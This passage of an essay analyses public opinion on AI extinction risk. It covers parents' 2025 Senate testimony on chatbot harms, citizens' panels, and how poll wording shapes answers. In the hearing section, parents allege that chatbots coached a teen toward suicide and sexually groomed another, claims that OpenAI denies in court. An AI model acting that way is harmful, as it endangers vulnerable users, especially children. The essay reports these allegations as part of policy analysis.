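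Parents have found it easiest to be heard on schools. In *Who's Missing from the AI Guidelines Conversation?*, Amy Love, who wrote a guide to AI for parents, complains that nearly every major discussion of technology, policy or education treats parents as an afterthought. In New York City in 2026, however, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and its allies met the schools chancellor and, News 12 reported, wanted no AI in classrooms until students had rigorous protections. Around that time, 29 of the city council's 51 members asked for an immediate pause on generative AI in education. In their letter, which Bamberger quotes in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*, they faulted the city's draft guidance for failing to address "the primary concerns of parents and education researchers."

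Love's complaint applies more to the extinction debate than to the one she had in mind, because school systems have parents' associations and an official whose job includes meeting them, while nobody has a comparable duty to meet parents about superintelligence.

### The parents who testified about chatbots

On September 16, 2025, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots." In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) calls it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety. Three of the five witnesses were parents, and none represented an AI company. The other two were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

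Shortly before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from seven chatbot providers about how they build, test and make money from their products (Tech Policy Press, *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). On the day of the hearing, another couple sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of their 13-year-old.

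Matthew Raine, a father from California, told the senators about his son Adam, who took his own life in April 2025 at age 16. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) said that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching him towards suicide." He said he knew his son and, looking back, could see how radically the chatbot had changed Adam's behavior and thinking. Adam's parents have sued OpenAI, which denies in court that it caused his death.

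Megan Garcia described how her son Sewell withdrew from real life in his last months while holding sexualized conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She said he spent that time "being exploited and sexually groomed by chatbots" when he should have been preparing for high school (Little Apple Post, 2025). Garcia accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety.

The third parent, a mother from Texas, testified as Jane Doe. Her son began to harm himself after long conversations on the same platform and was in a residential treatment facility at the time of the hearing. She told the senators that Apple's store had offered the app as "fun and safe" for children of 12 and over, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025). She said the family had taken every precaution it could think of, but her son had got past them. Both mothers had sued Character.AI, its founders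 and Google, according to CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*. After the hearing, Character.AI expressed sympathy for the families.

The witnesses asked for mandatory safety testing of chatbots and possibly for checks on users' ages. *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described their testimony as part of a growing common ground between advocates of children's online safety and people concerned with AI safety more generally. But both requests were about suicide and self-harm among children, not human extinction.

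Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing and a father of three, had also been the senior Republican at the July 2023 hearing. There he heard about catastrophe from a chief executive, Amodei, and two professors, Bengio and Russell, whereas this time he heard about chatbots from parents. The difference is weak evidence that anyone kept parents out of the first discussion, because committees look for witnesses with first-hand knowledge. The three parents could describe a particular child, the product he used and what happened to him, but no parent can give that kind of testimony about extinction.

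Some of what they said still bears on the argument that AI could destroy humanity, which relies partly on the claim that competition will push companies to release systems before they understand the dangers. Garcia and Doe offered evidence about how one company had behaved in a race for users. Raine cited Sam Altman's remark about releasing AI to the world and learning from the feedback while the stakes were still low, and asked for whom they were low. That question is close to Sherman's complaint about authorization, but Raine was speaking about a child who had already died. A company that failed to protect teenagers from a chatbot may also be careless with more dangerous systems, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because preventing the two harms involves quite different skills and incentives.

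The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) also shows how an organizer's choices affect what a legislature learns. All three parents who testified believed that chatbots had harmed their children. Parents whose children had found a chatbot useful, or had come to no harm, did not testify, as the hearing's title would suggest. The written record contains further statements, including one from Dawn Hawkins of the Digital Childhood Alliance, an advocacy group. It also reprints a survey on AI, which is a better source than any witness for what parents as a whole think.

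### Citizens chosen by lot

Organizers of a citizens' panel leave the choice of whom to invite largely to chance. They usually send letters to thousands of random addresses, ask who is willing to take part, and select members from those who reply so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts, discuss what they heard and write recommendations.

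Organizers rarely select for parenthood, but a lottery tends to include parents. If 30 percent of adults have a child at home, a panel of 60 will have about 18 of them, and usually between 11 and 25. A panel of 11 has only a 2 percent chance of having none. These figures hold only if parents accept invitations as readily as other people do, and someone with a toddler may find it hard to give up several weekends. Payment and childcare make it easier for parents to take part.

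Connected by Data, a British campaign group, assembled the People's Panel on AI for the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its eleven members, chosen by lot to reflect a range of backgrounds, attended a series of public events in London called the AI Fringe and questioned the speakers. Professional facilitators helped them discuss what they had learned. At the end of the week, the panel presented its recommendations to an audience from government, industry and charities. It called for a global body to govern AI that included citizens alongside experts and governments, a central place for citizens in British decisions, more openness, and help for workers whose jobs would change.

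The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to it. The countries at Bletchley had published their declaration two days before the panel's members finished. The Fringe covered AI in general, and nobody asked the panel to judge the risk of extinction, though a call for global governance is compatible with taking that risk seriously.

Belgium gave its panel more time and an official sponsor. During the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry brought together 60 residents, drawn by lot, for three weekends between February and April. They learned how AI works and where Europeans use it, discussed its effects with specialists, and then wrote a common vision of AI in the EU. They accepted AI as a tool, provided that it served people and that humans kept control of important decisions, and they stressed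 education. The organizers passed the report to Belgian and European politicians, but the EU had already agreed on the main terms of its AI Act in December 2023. The panel's task was to describe what Europeans should want from AI, and it did not assess the chance of humans losing control of it altogether.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a more rigorous method, the deliberative poll, which measures whether discussion changes people's minds. Researchers survey a large sample of people, who then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question a panel of experts and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussion, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of events in the news.

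In October 2023 the laboratory ran such a poll on chatbots for Meta, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, more participants thought AI had a positive impact. They were willing to accept chatbots that act like humans as long as users know what they are talking to. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them.

This result counts against a common assumption among campaigners that people who learn more about AI will want less of it. But it is weak evidence of how people view extinction risk, because Meta wanted to know how its chatbots should behave, and people who spend a weekend on that question may well come away liking chatbots more. The participants were not asked whether companies should build superintelligence at all. A deliberative poll that asked them this, with briefings from both Bengio and Ng,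 would test the campaigners' assumption much better than any of these three panels did.

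## Polls on AI and human extinction, and how wording changes the answer

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. Far fewer call it likely, and fewer still mention it unprompted. Depending on the question, the share who seem to fear extinction ranges from 4 percent to more than 70 percent.

### American opinion in September 2026

The London research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, while Jacob Coxon's warning was still in the news. It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain," 20 percent called it significant and 26 percent moderate. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 15 percent saw a small risk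 and 7 percent none, which leaves about 15 percent who couldn't say.

The two parties' voters differed less on this than on most issues. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. According to the breakdown in *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, 17 percent of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the gap came from the "significant" answer, which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose.

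Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

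Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. Many of the 73 percent who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments armed with AI rather than a system that escapes control.

Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.5 points and Public First's is 2.2, but only Quinnipiac's allows for weighting. Public First's figure is exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,064 people. With a similar allowance for weighting, it would be about 2.7 points, so the difference in precision is smaller than it appears. Quinnipiac also has a probability sample, because it calls random landline and cell phone numbers.

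### Slow down, pause or stop

A majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly, though its size depends on the choices pollsters offer. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked only about speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast," compared with around half of Republicans.

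Public First asked people whether AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Respondents favored the pause by 48 percent to 31. Quinnipiac offered four options instead of two. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Some of those who chose a pause in the first poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

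The phrase "good enough" also gives people a reason unrelated to extinction to choose a pause. Someone who sees no need for better chatbots than today's can choose that answer without fearing AI.

Support for caution shrinks when it requires a trade-off. Public First asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if making AI safer required it. Sputnik reports that 43 percent said yes, while 37 percent would rather accept the risk and keep the lead.

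### Outside the United States

Pollsters in other countries have asked less about extinction and more about AI in general. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that in the median country 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Concern was most common in the United States and Italy, at about half of adults, and least common in South Korea, at 16 percent. American figures on extinction therefore probably overstate how worried people are in the rest of the world.

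YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain in January 2025 for Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Sixty percent favored a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 87 percent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Neither question measured how many Britons expect extinction. The ban, for example, would appeal equally to people worried about losing their jobs.

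### Possible, worrying or likely

When a poll asks whether AI *could* destroy humanity, a person who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 can truthfully say yes. She can also call the risk "moderate" or even "significant," because in ordinary speech a risk is large if either the chance or the damage is large.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that polled 2,444 US adults later that month, pointed out that respondents could have meant that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that thinking about it made them anxious. It therefore asked about worry and probability separately. Only 28 percent worried a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects in daily life. Nine percent thought AI was at least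 moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty years.

The table lists these results with others. In one poll, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent of registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

| What the pollster asked | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
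| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Public First for Politico, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | 63% at least moderate |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to end the human race? | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Is human extinction because of AI likely? | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% of registered voters say likely |
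| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which cause of human extinction is the most likely? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% choose AI |

The polls in the table differ in year and sample as well as wording. The cleanest comparison is between Rethink Priorities' two time limits, because the same people answered both questions in the same survey. Shortening the time limit from fifty years to ten cut the figure by more than half.

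The bottom row, unlike the others, measures how AI ranks among the dangers. Forty-two percent of the sample thought nuclear war was more likely to kill everyone, but someone can think that and still consider AI quite dangerous. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 4 percent figure as the share of Americans who take the danger from AI seriously.

### YouGov's redesign

YouGov's 46 percent came from its second poll on the subject. The first, of 20,810 adults in early April 2023, asked about concern over extinction after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned a warning by technology leaders of "profound risks to society and humanity." Critics on social media objected that these questions primed people to be afraid.

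YouGov then ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the question on intelligence and moved the question about the warning to the end. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. The critics were wrong about the level of concern, which barely changed. In the new poll, 18 percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, compared with 19 and 27 percent in the first.

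AI ranked fifth of the nine threats on the longer list, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52), and just ahead of an act of God (42). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race.

Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned. That is well below the 66 percent for nuclear weapons, although nuclear war is only one way humanity could end. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than the broader event that includes it because the story is easier to picture.

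YouGov also tested how wording affects support for a pause. A third of the sample was simply asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57 percent supported it. Another third first read about the open letter from technology leaders, and 61 percent supported the pause. The rest read about both the letter and its critics, and 60 percent supported it. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each group had only about 333 people, so the test could not reliably distinguish a difference smaller than roughly 7 points from chance.

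The difference was larger when Rethink Priorities changed the question further, to say that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed. Support was 51 percent, still about twice the 25 percent who were opposed, and 20 percent were neutral.

The description of AI may matter more than any of this. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48 percent did when Rethink Priorities asked a similar question. A computer that thinks for itself is easy to fear, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between "good" and "harm," so the description can't explain the whole difference.

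### Asking for a number

Asking for a percentage should avoid the vagueness of words like "concerned" and "likely." In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked another 2,407 Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent and the most common was about 1 percent (Rethink Priorities, 2023). An estimated 13 percent of adults would have answered exactly zero. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average, so the average alone describes few of the respondents.

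A 15 percent chance by 2100 conflicts less with the low ten-year figure than it seems to. If the risk were spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, it would be about 10 percent in the first fifty years and about 2 percent in the first ten, which hardly anyone would call "moderately likely."

People don't always mean the numbers they give, though. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many respondents who answer "50 percent" mean only that they have no idea. Rethink Priorities cautioned that its respondents might not firmly grasp what the different probabilities implied, and that their answers could depend heavily on the question's wording.

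The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies predictions, tested how much the way a question is asked changes the answer. It asked some members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was about 5 percent. Others first saw the odds of several rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in so many." Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median was about 2 percent in the first group and about 1 in 30 million in the second.

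Both formats influence people's answers. On a percentage scale, 1 percent feels like the smallest acceptable answer, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still choose it. A list of rare events makes it easier to express a much smaller chance, but it also encourages people to put extinction in the same class as lightning strikes. The two medians would justify very different policies. A 2 percent chance would make AI one of the greatest dangers anyone alive has faced, while a government could reasonably ignore a chance of 1 in 30 million.

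The public's numbers are therefore close to useless as estimates of the danger. We also can't use them to judge whether the public is more or less worried than another group, unless both groups answered in the same format. Rankings are more consistent across question formats. Nuclear war ranks above AI whether people rate each cause, pick one from a list or name their own.

### When nobody mentions AI

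From July 31 to August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, in an open-ended question, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked the results by hand. Rethink Priorities estimates that 9 percent of Britons would name AI. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42), pandemics (37) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25).

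The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had asked a similar question in the United States and the Netherlands. About 7 percent of American respondents and 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI.

In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of causes and let them choose up to three. AI was chosen by 17 percent, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in the open-ended survey a year later. The real effect of the list is probably larger, because almost everyone in the open-ended survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Most causes should therefore have scored higher in the open-ended survey. Climate change did, rising from 38 percent to 58, but AI fell.

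Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may have already thought of it but been afraid of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list makes it feel like a respectable answer. The second explanation would mean that open-ended questions undercount people who are worried. A year and a half of news about AI agents has probably made the subject less embarrassing since 2024, so repeating the British survey now would help show which explanation is right.

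Even these questions were only partly open, because they prompted people to think about extinction. In ordinary conversation the subject may come up less often, or alongside other concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times, brought up *The Terminator*, but his first concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

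### Why people disagree with the extinction statement

In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities also showed people the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. An estimated 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up survey, 31 percent disagreed. The researchers asked them why and coded their answers by theme.

According to Rethink Priorities, the most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other problems mattered more. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent gave this reason, often citing climate change or the pandemics and nuclear war that the statement mentions. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Another 23 percent said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 percent said that it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups thought that people would always control AI (9 percent), stressed its benefits (9 percent) or considered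 it incapable of harm, usually because it has no feelings (5 percent), and a few blamed science fiction.

Fewer than a third of the sample disagreed, so those who gave outright disbelief as their reason made up only about 7 percent of everyone asked. More people rejected the comparison with nuclear war than rejected the danger. Some of them might support strict rules for AI, and a few said so. The 59 percent who agreed may be just as divided on policy, since the statement doesn't propose any.

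The "not yet" answers are now the most dated. One respondent reasoned that AI couldn't be close to dangerous because Siri still couldn't take down a text message properly. Another remembered writing a school paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later." People who based their answers on how weak AI systems seemed in 2023 have had good reason to reconsider, but nobody has followed up to find out whether they did.

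### Agreement, weak opinions and careless answers

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave the standard demonstration in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60 percent of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57 percent of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals.

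The same pattern seems to affect opinions on AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. When asked whether using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, 45 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The survey also asked whether it would make life worse. If people had answered consistently, about 26 percent would have agreed and 45 percent disagreed, but 35 percent agreed and 35 percent disagreed. Agreement with each statement was about 10 points higher than disagreement with its opposite. Americans therefore look either optimistic or evenly split, depending on which question is reported.

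A poll on the extinction statement has the same weakness, because it asks people whether they agree. Correcting for a 10-point pull toward agreement would make the 59% to 26% result much closer, though more people would still agree than disagree. Asking people to choose between two opposed statements, as Public First did on the pause, avoids the problem.

Some respondents have no opinion until the pollster asks for one. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act," which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Rethink Priorities worried about such "pseudo-opinions" on AI in 2023, when the subject was new to most people. Later polls show signs of them too. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 37 percent neither agreed nor disagreed that creating AI was a matter of right and wrong. The Blaze reports that in Politico's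 poll, 22 percent of all adults had no view on a pause, compared with 13 percent of Harris voters and 16 percent of Trump voters. The rest of the sample, largely people who hadn't voted, must have been much more likely than either group to have no view.

General attitudes towards AI are fairly stable. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey in which 1,241 people answered the same questions twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly stable answers and 0 would mean no connection. Their answers about how often they used AI were only slightly more consistent, with a correlation of 0.66. The survey had no question on extinction, and answers on that topic may well be less stable.

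Some respondents also click through online surveys without reading them, most often in opt-in panels. In one test by the Pew Research Center, 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a license to operate a nuclear submarine. In a December 2023 YouGov poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a probability sample, 3 percent agreed.

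Careless answers distort small figures much more than large ones. Suppose 13 percent of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and 5 percent of a sample choose the first answer on every list. If "almost certain" comes first, the poll will report about 17 percent, an overstatement of nearly a third. The share who see at least a moderate risk would rise by only about 2 points, from 61 percent to 63. So the finding that most Americans see a real risk is fairly reliable, but the 17 percent figure is more doubtful. The same doubt applies to the tenth of YouGov's 2023 sample who were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens. Some may be very anxious, and others may have carelessly marked the same answer for every cause.

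Careless answers are most common among young people, so they could also create a false difference between age groups. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. Careless answers probably don't explain all of this gap. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which uses a probability sample, found that 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older.

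### Who pays for the poll

Many polls on AI come from groups that want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Just under two-thirds of the 2,000 US adults surveyed backed a pause until safety is proven. The survey went out by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette describes all the respondents as randomly selected, but a random draw from a panel of volunteers isn't a random sample of the country.

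A sponsor's influence is easiest to see in the wording of the questions. The advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63 percent said yes and 17 percent said no. The question includes reasons to say yes but none to say no, and it is only about whether danger is possible, so even someone who rejects the extinction argument, such as Andrew Ng, could truthfully answer yes.

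Yet campaign groups don't always get the highest numbers. Demand Progress also asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76 percent said yes. A year later the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no stake in the issue, found 86 percent in favor of making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The results differ partly because Demand Progress offered "unsure" as an answer, which 12 percent chose. Among people with an opinion, support was 86 percent in the first poll and about 91 percent in the second. The campaigners' polls on safety rules are therefore broadly believable.

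Readers can't see the polls that sponsors decided not to publish. A group that tests ten questions and releases only the three with the most favorable results can mislead readers even if none of the questions is biased. This applies to AI companies as much as to their critics.

### Whether concern has risen

Some of the 27-point gap between YouGov's 46 percent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in 2026 may be a real rise in fear of extinction, but nobody can tell how much, because the polls used different questions and methods. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially* threaten human survival. YouGov used an opt-in online panel, and Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone.

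Pollsters can measure a trend only by asking the same question in the same way each time. Most of the questions they have repeated recently are about AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55 percent of Americans in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025, a rise too large to be chance. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show a smaller rise, from 69 to 74 percent, in the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Gallup (2026), which runs a repeated survey with Bentley University, also found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive, with the largest decline among young adults.

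The warnings of September 2026 didn't add to this. When the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question about harm and good at the end of that month, 53 percent expected more harm. That was slightly fewer than in March, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Daily worry also changed little in 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked about it in April and again in early June, just after the extinction statement made headlines. The share who worried little or not at all fell from 72 percent to 68. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random person from the June survey had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a random person from the April one, where 50 percent would mean no change.

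Neither question was about extinction, so news about extinction may still have changed what people think about it. But concern about extinction seems hard to separate from general concern about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38 percent were very concerned about AI, and in its September poll, 38 percent were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many people may answer both Quinnipiac questions based on the same general feeling about AI.

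Polls that repeat a question can detect rapid changes in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no significant change between February–March and June–July 2026 in the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for the country (42 percent, then 39 percent). Over the same period, opposition to new data centers near people's homes rose from 49 percent to 61 percent.

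## Whether parents think differently about AI risk

People who argue that parents should speak for children would expect parents to see the danger differently from similar adults without children. Some parents say they do. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three who studies AI's effects on jobs. In September 2026, she was reading warnings about human extinction on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school, and she stopped abruptly. She knew the subject from her work, but said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

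Her account is believable, but a woman without children might have stopped too. Finding out whether parents react differently requires comparing them with people who don't have children, and pollsters have published very few such comparisons.

### Missing figures and small samples

No published results from a major poll appear to compare parents with other adults on extinction, the pace of AI or regulation. Bryson Gillette breaks down its results by sex, age, party, income and education, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) by party, age and use of AI. The Blaze asked Politico for more detail about the respondents to Politico's September poll but had no reply by its deadline. Some pollsters may have the figures in their detailed tables, though Jain's are for paying subscribers.

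Most polls are too small to show a modest difference between parents and other adults, even if they published results for each group. In a poll of 300 parents and 700 other adults where about half of each group fears extinction, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/300 + 0.25/700), or about 7 percentage points.

Weighting widens the margin of error. In a spring 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 weighted answers were only as precise as about 790 unweighted ones, and the same loss of precision would widen the 7-point margin to almost 9. If parents were 5 points more worried than other adults, a poll with that margin would detect the difference only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference" between 300 parents and everyone else is therefore weak evidence that the two groups are equally worried.

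### Parents of young children like AI more

In two surveys in March and April 2026, YouGov found that parents of children under 18 were more positive about AI than other American adults. This is the best available comparison, and it points away from Sherman's argument, though it covers attitudes to AI in general.

| Answer | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on my own life will be positive | 44% | 27% |
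| Hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% |
| Excited about advances in AI | 28% | 13% |
| A great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 12% | 4% |
| Letting children use AI tools is a bad idea | 42% | 58% |

YouGov's article doesn't give the number of parents. Its overall percentages imply that they made up roughly a fifth of each sample of about 1,100, or a little over 200 people. The margin of error on the 17-point gap in the first row would then be about 9 points after weighting, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

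Fathers were more likely than mothers to think it a good idea to let children use AI tools (37 percent compared with 24 percent). But mothers were also less likely than other adults to call it a bad idea (43 percent compared with 58 percent), so fathers alone don't account for the difference between parents and other adults.

These results don't show that parents worry less about extinction, since a parent can find a chatbot useful for homework and still fear what later AI systems might do. YouGov also compared parents with everyone who has no child under 18, a group that includes many retired people. Probably about half of that group are parents of grown children. The surveys therefore provide some evidence about people who are raising children now, but much weaker evidence about whether having a child changes how a person thinks.

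### What parents say they worry about

Other surveys cover only parents. *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025), by the family-policy group Capita, reports on an October 2025 survey of American parents of children under 12, conducted with YouGov. Nineteen percent expected AI to improve their family's long-term economic security, 44 percent expected it to reduce that security, and 38 percent expected no real change.

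Those answers are pessimistic, but the survey included no non-parents, so it can't show whether parenthood is related to the pessimism. If only 10 percent of other adults expected AI to make them more secure, parents would be the more optimistic group. Answers also varied widely among parents. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers to expect a benefit (26 percent to 13 percent), and parents aged 18 to 33 were almost three times as likely as those over 45.

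Some survey questions apply only to parents, so the answers can't be compared with those of non-parents. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked 746 British parents of children under 30 how they felt about AI's effect on their child's career. Half were worried and 15 percent were excited. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, only 31 percent had talked with their child about how AI might affect the child's career.

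The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1* found in September 2026 that strong majorities of American parents backed a pause, whatever their level of education. Other adults might back it even more strongly, since YouGov found them more opposed than parents to children using AI.

Parents can also fear both AI and keeping their children away from it. Urbain (2025), in *Anxious parents face tough choices on AI*, interviewed an Israeli father who worried that his sons wouldn't be able to tell AI from reality and planned to wait before letting them use it. A father of three feared that AI would become a shortcut around learning. But a mother in Kentucky was already exploring AI with her seven-year-old because she thought it was inevitable and wanted to give him a head start.

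None of these worries is about human survival. In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked all adults about technology in general. It found that 79 percent were concerned about its effect on children's development, while 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Parents may well rank the two in the same order. A headline that parents fear AI is therefore weak evidence that they fear extinction. A parent who wants chatbots out of the classroom may have no view on superintelligence.

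### Age, sex and the decision to have children

Even if a poll found that parents worry more about extinction than other adults do, parenthood might not be the cause, because the two groups differ in other ways. A difference that affects both who is a parent and what people think is called a confounder.

Age is the most obvious alternative explanation for a gap between parents and other adults. *The role of parenthood in worry about overheating in homes*, a study with about 950 people in each of Britain and the United States, had too many of the youngest adults among its non-parents in both countries. Retired people also rarely have young children. Suppose that 60 percent of adults under 30 fear extinction, along with 50 percent of those aged 30 to 64 and 30 percent of those 65 and older, and that having children makes no difference at any age. If a tenth of parents are under 30 and the rest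 are aged 30 to 64, 51 percent of parents will be afraid. If 20 percent of the other adults are under 30, 50 percent are aged 30 to 64 and 30 percent are 65 or older, 46 percent of them will be afraid. A poll would then show a 5-point gap due entirely to age.

Age is hard to correct for by guesswork because its effect depends on the question. The Los Angeles Times reports that adults under 30 are more concerned about AI than those 60 and older, and the Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern was still rising among adults under 30 after leveling off among those 30 and older. But when Bryson Gillette asked whether anyone should develop AI as capable as human experts, those who opposed doing so under present conditions tended to be older than those who supported it.

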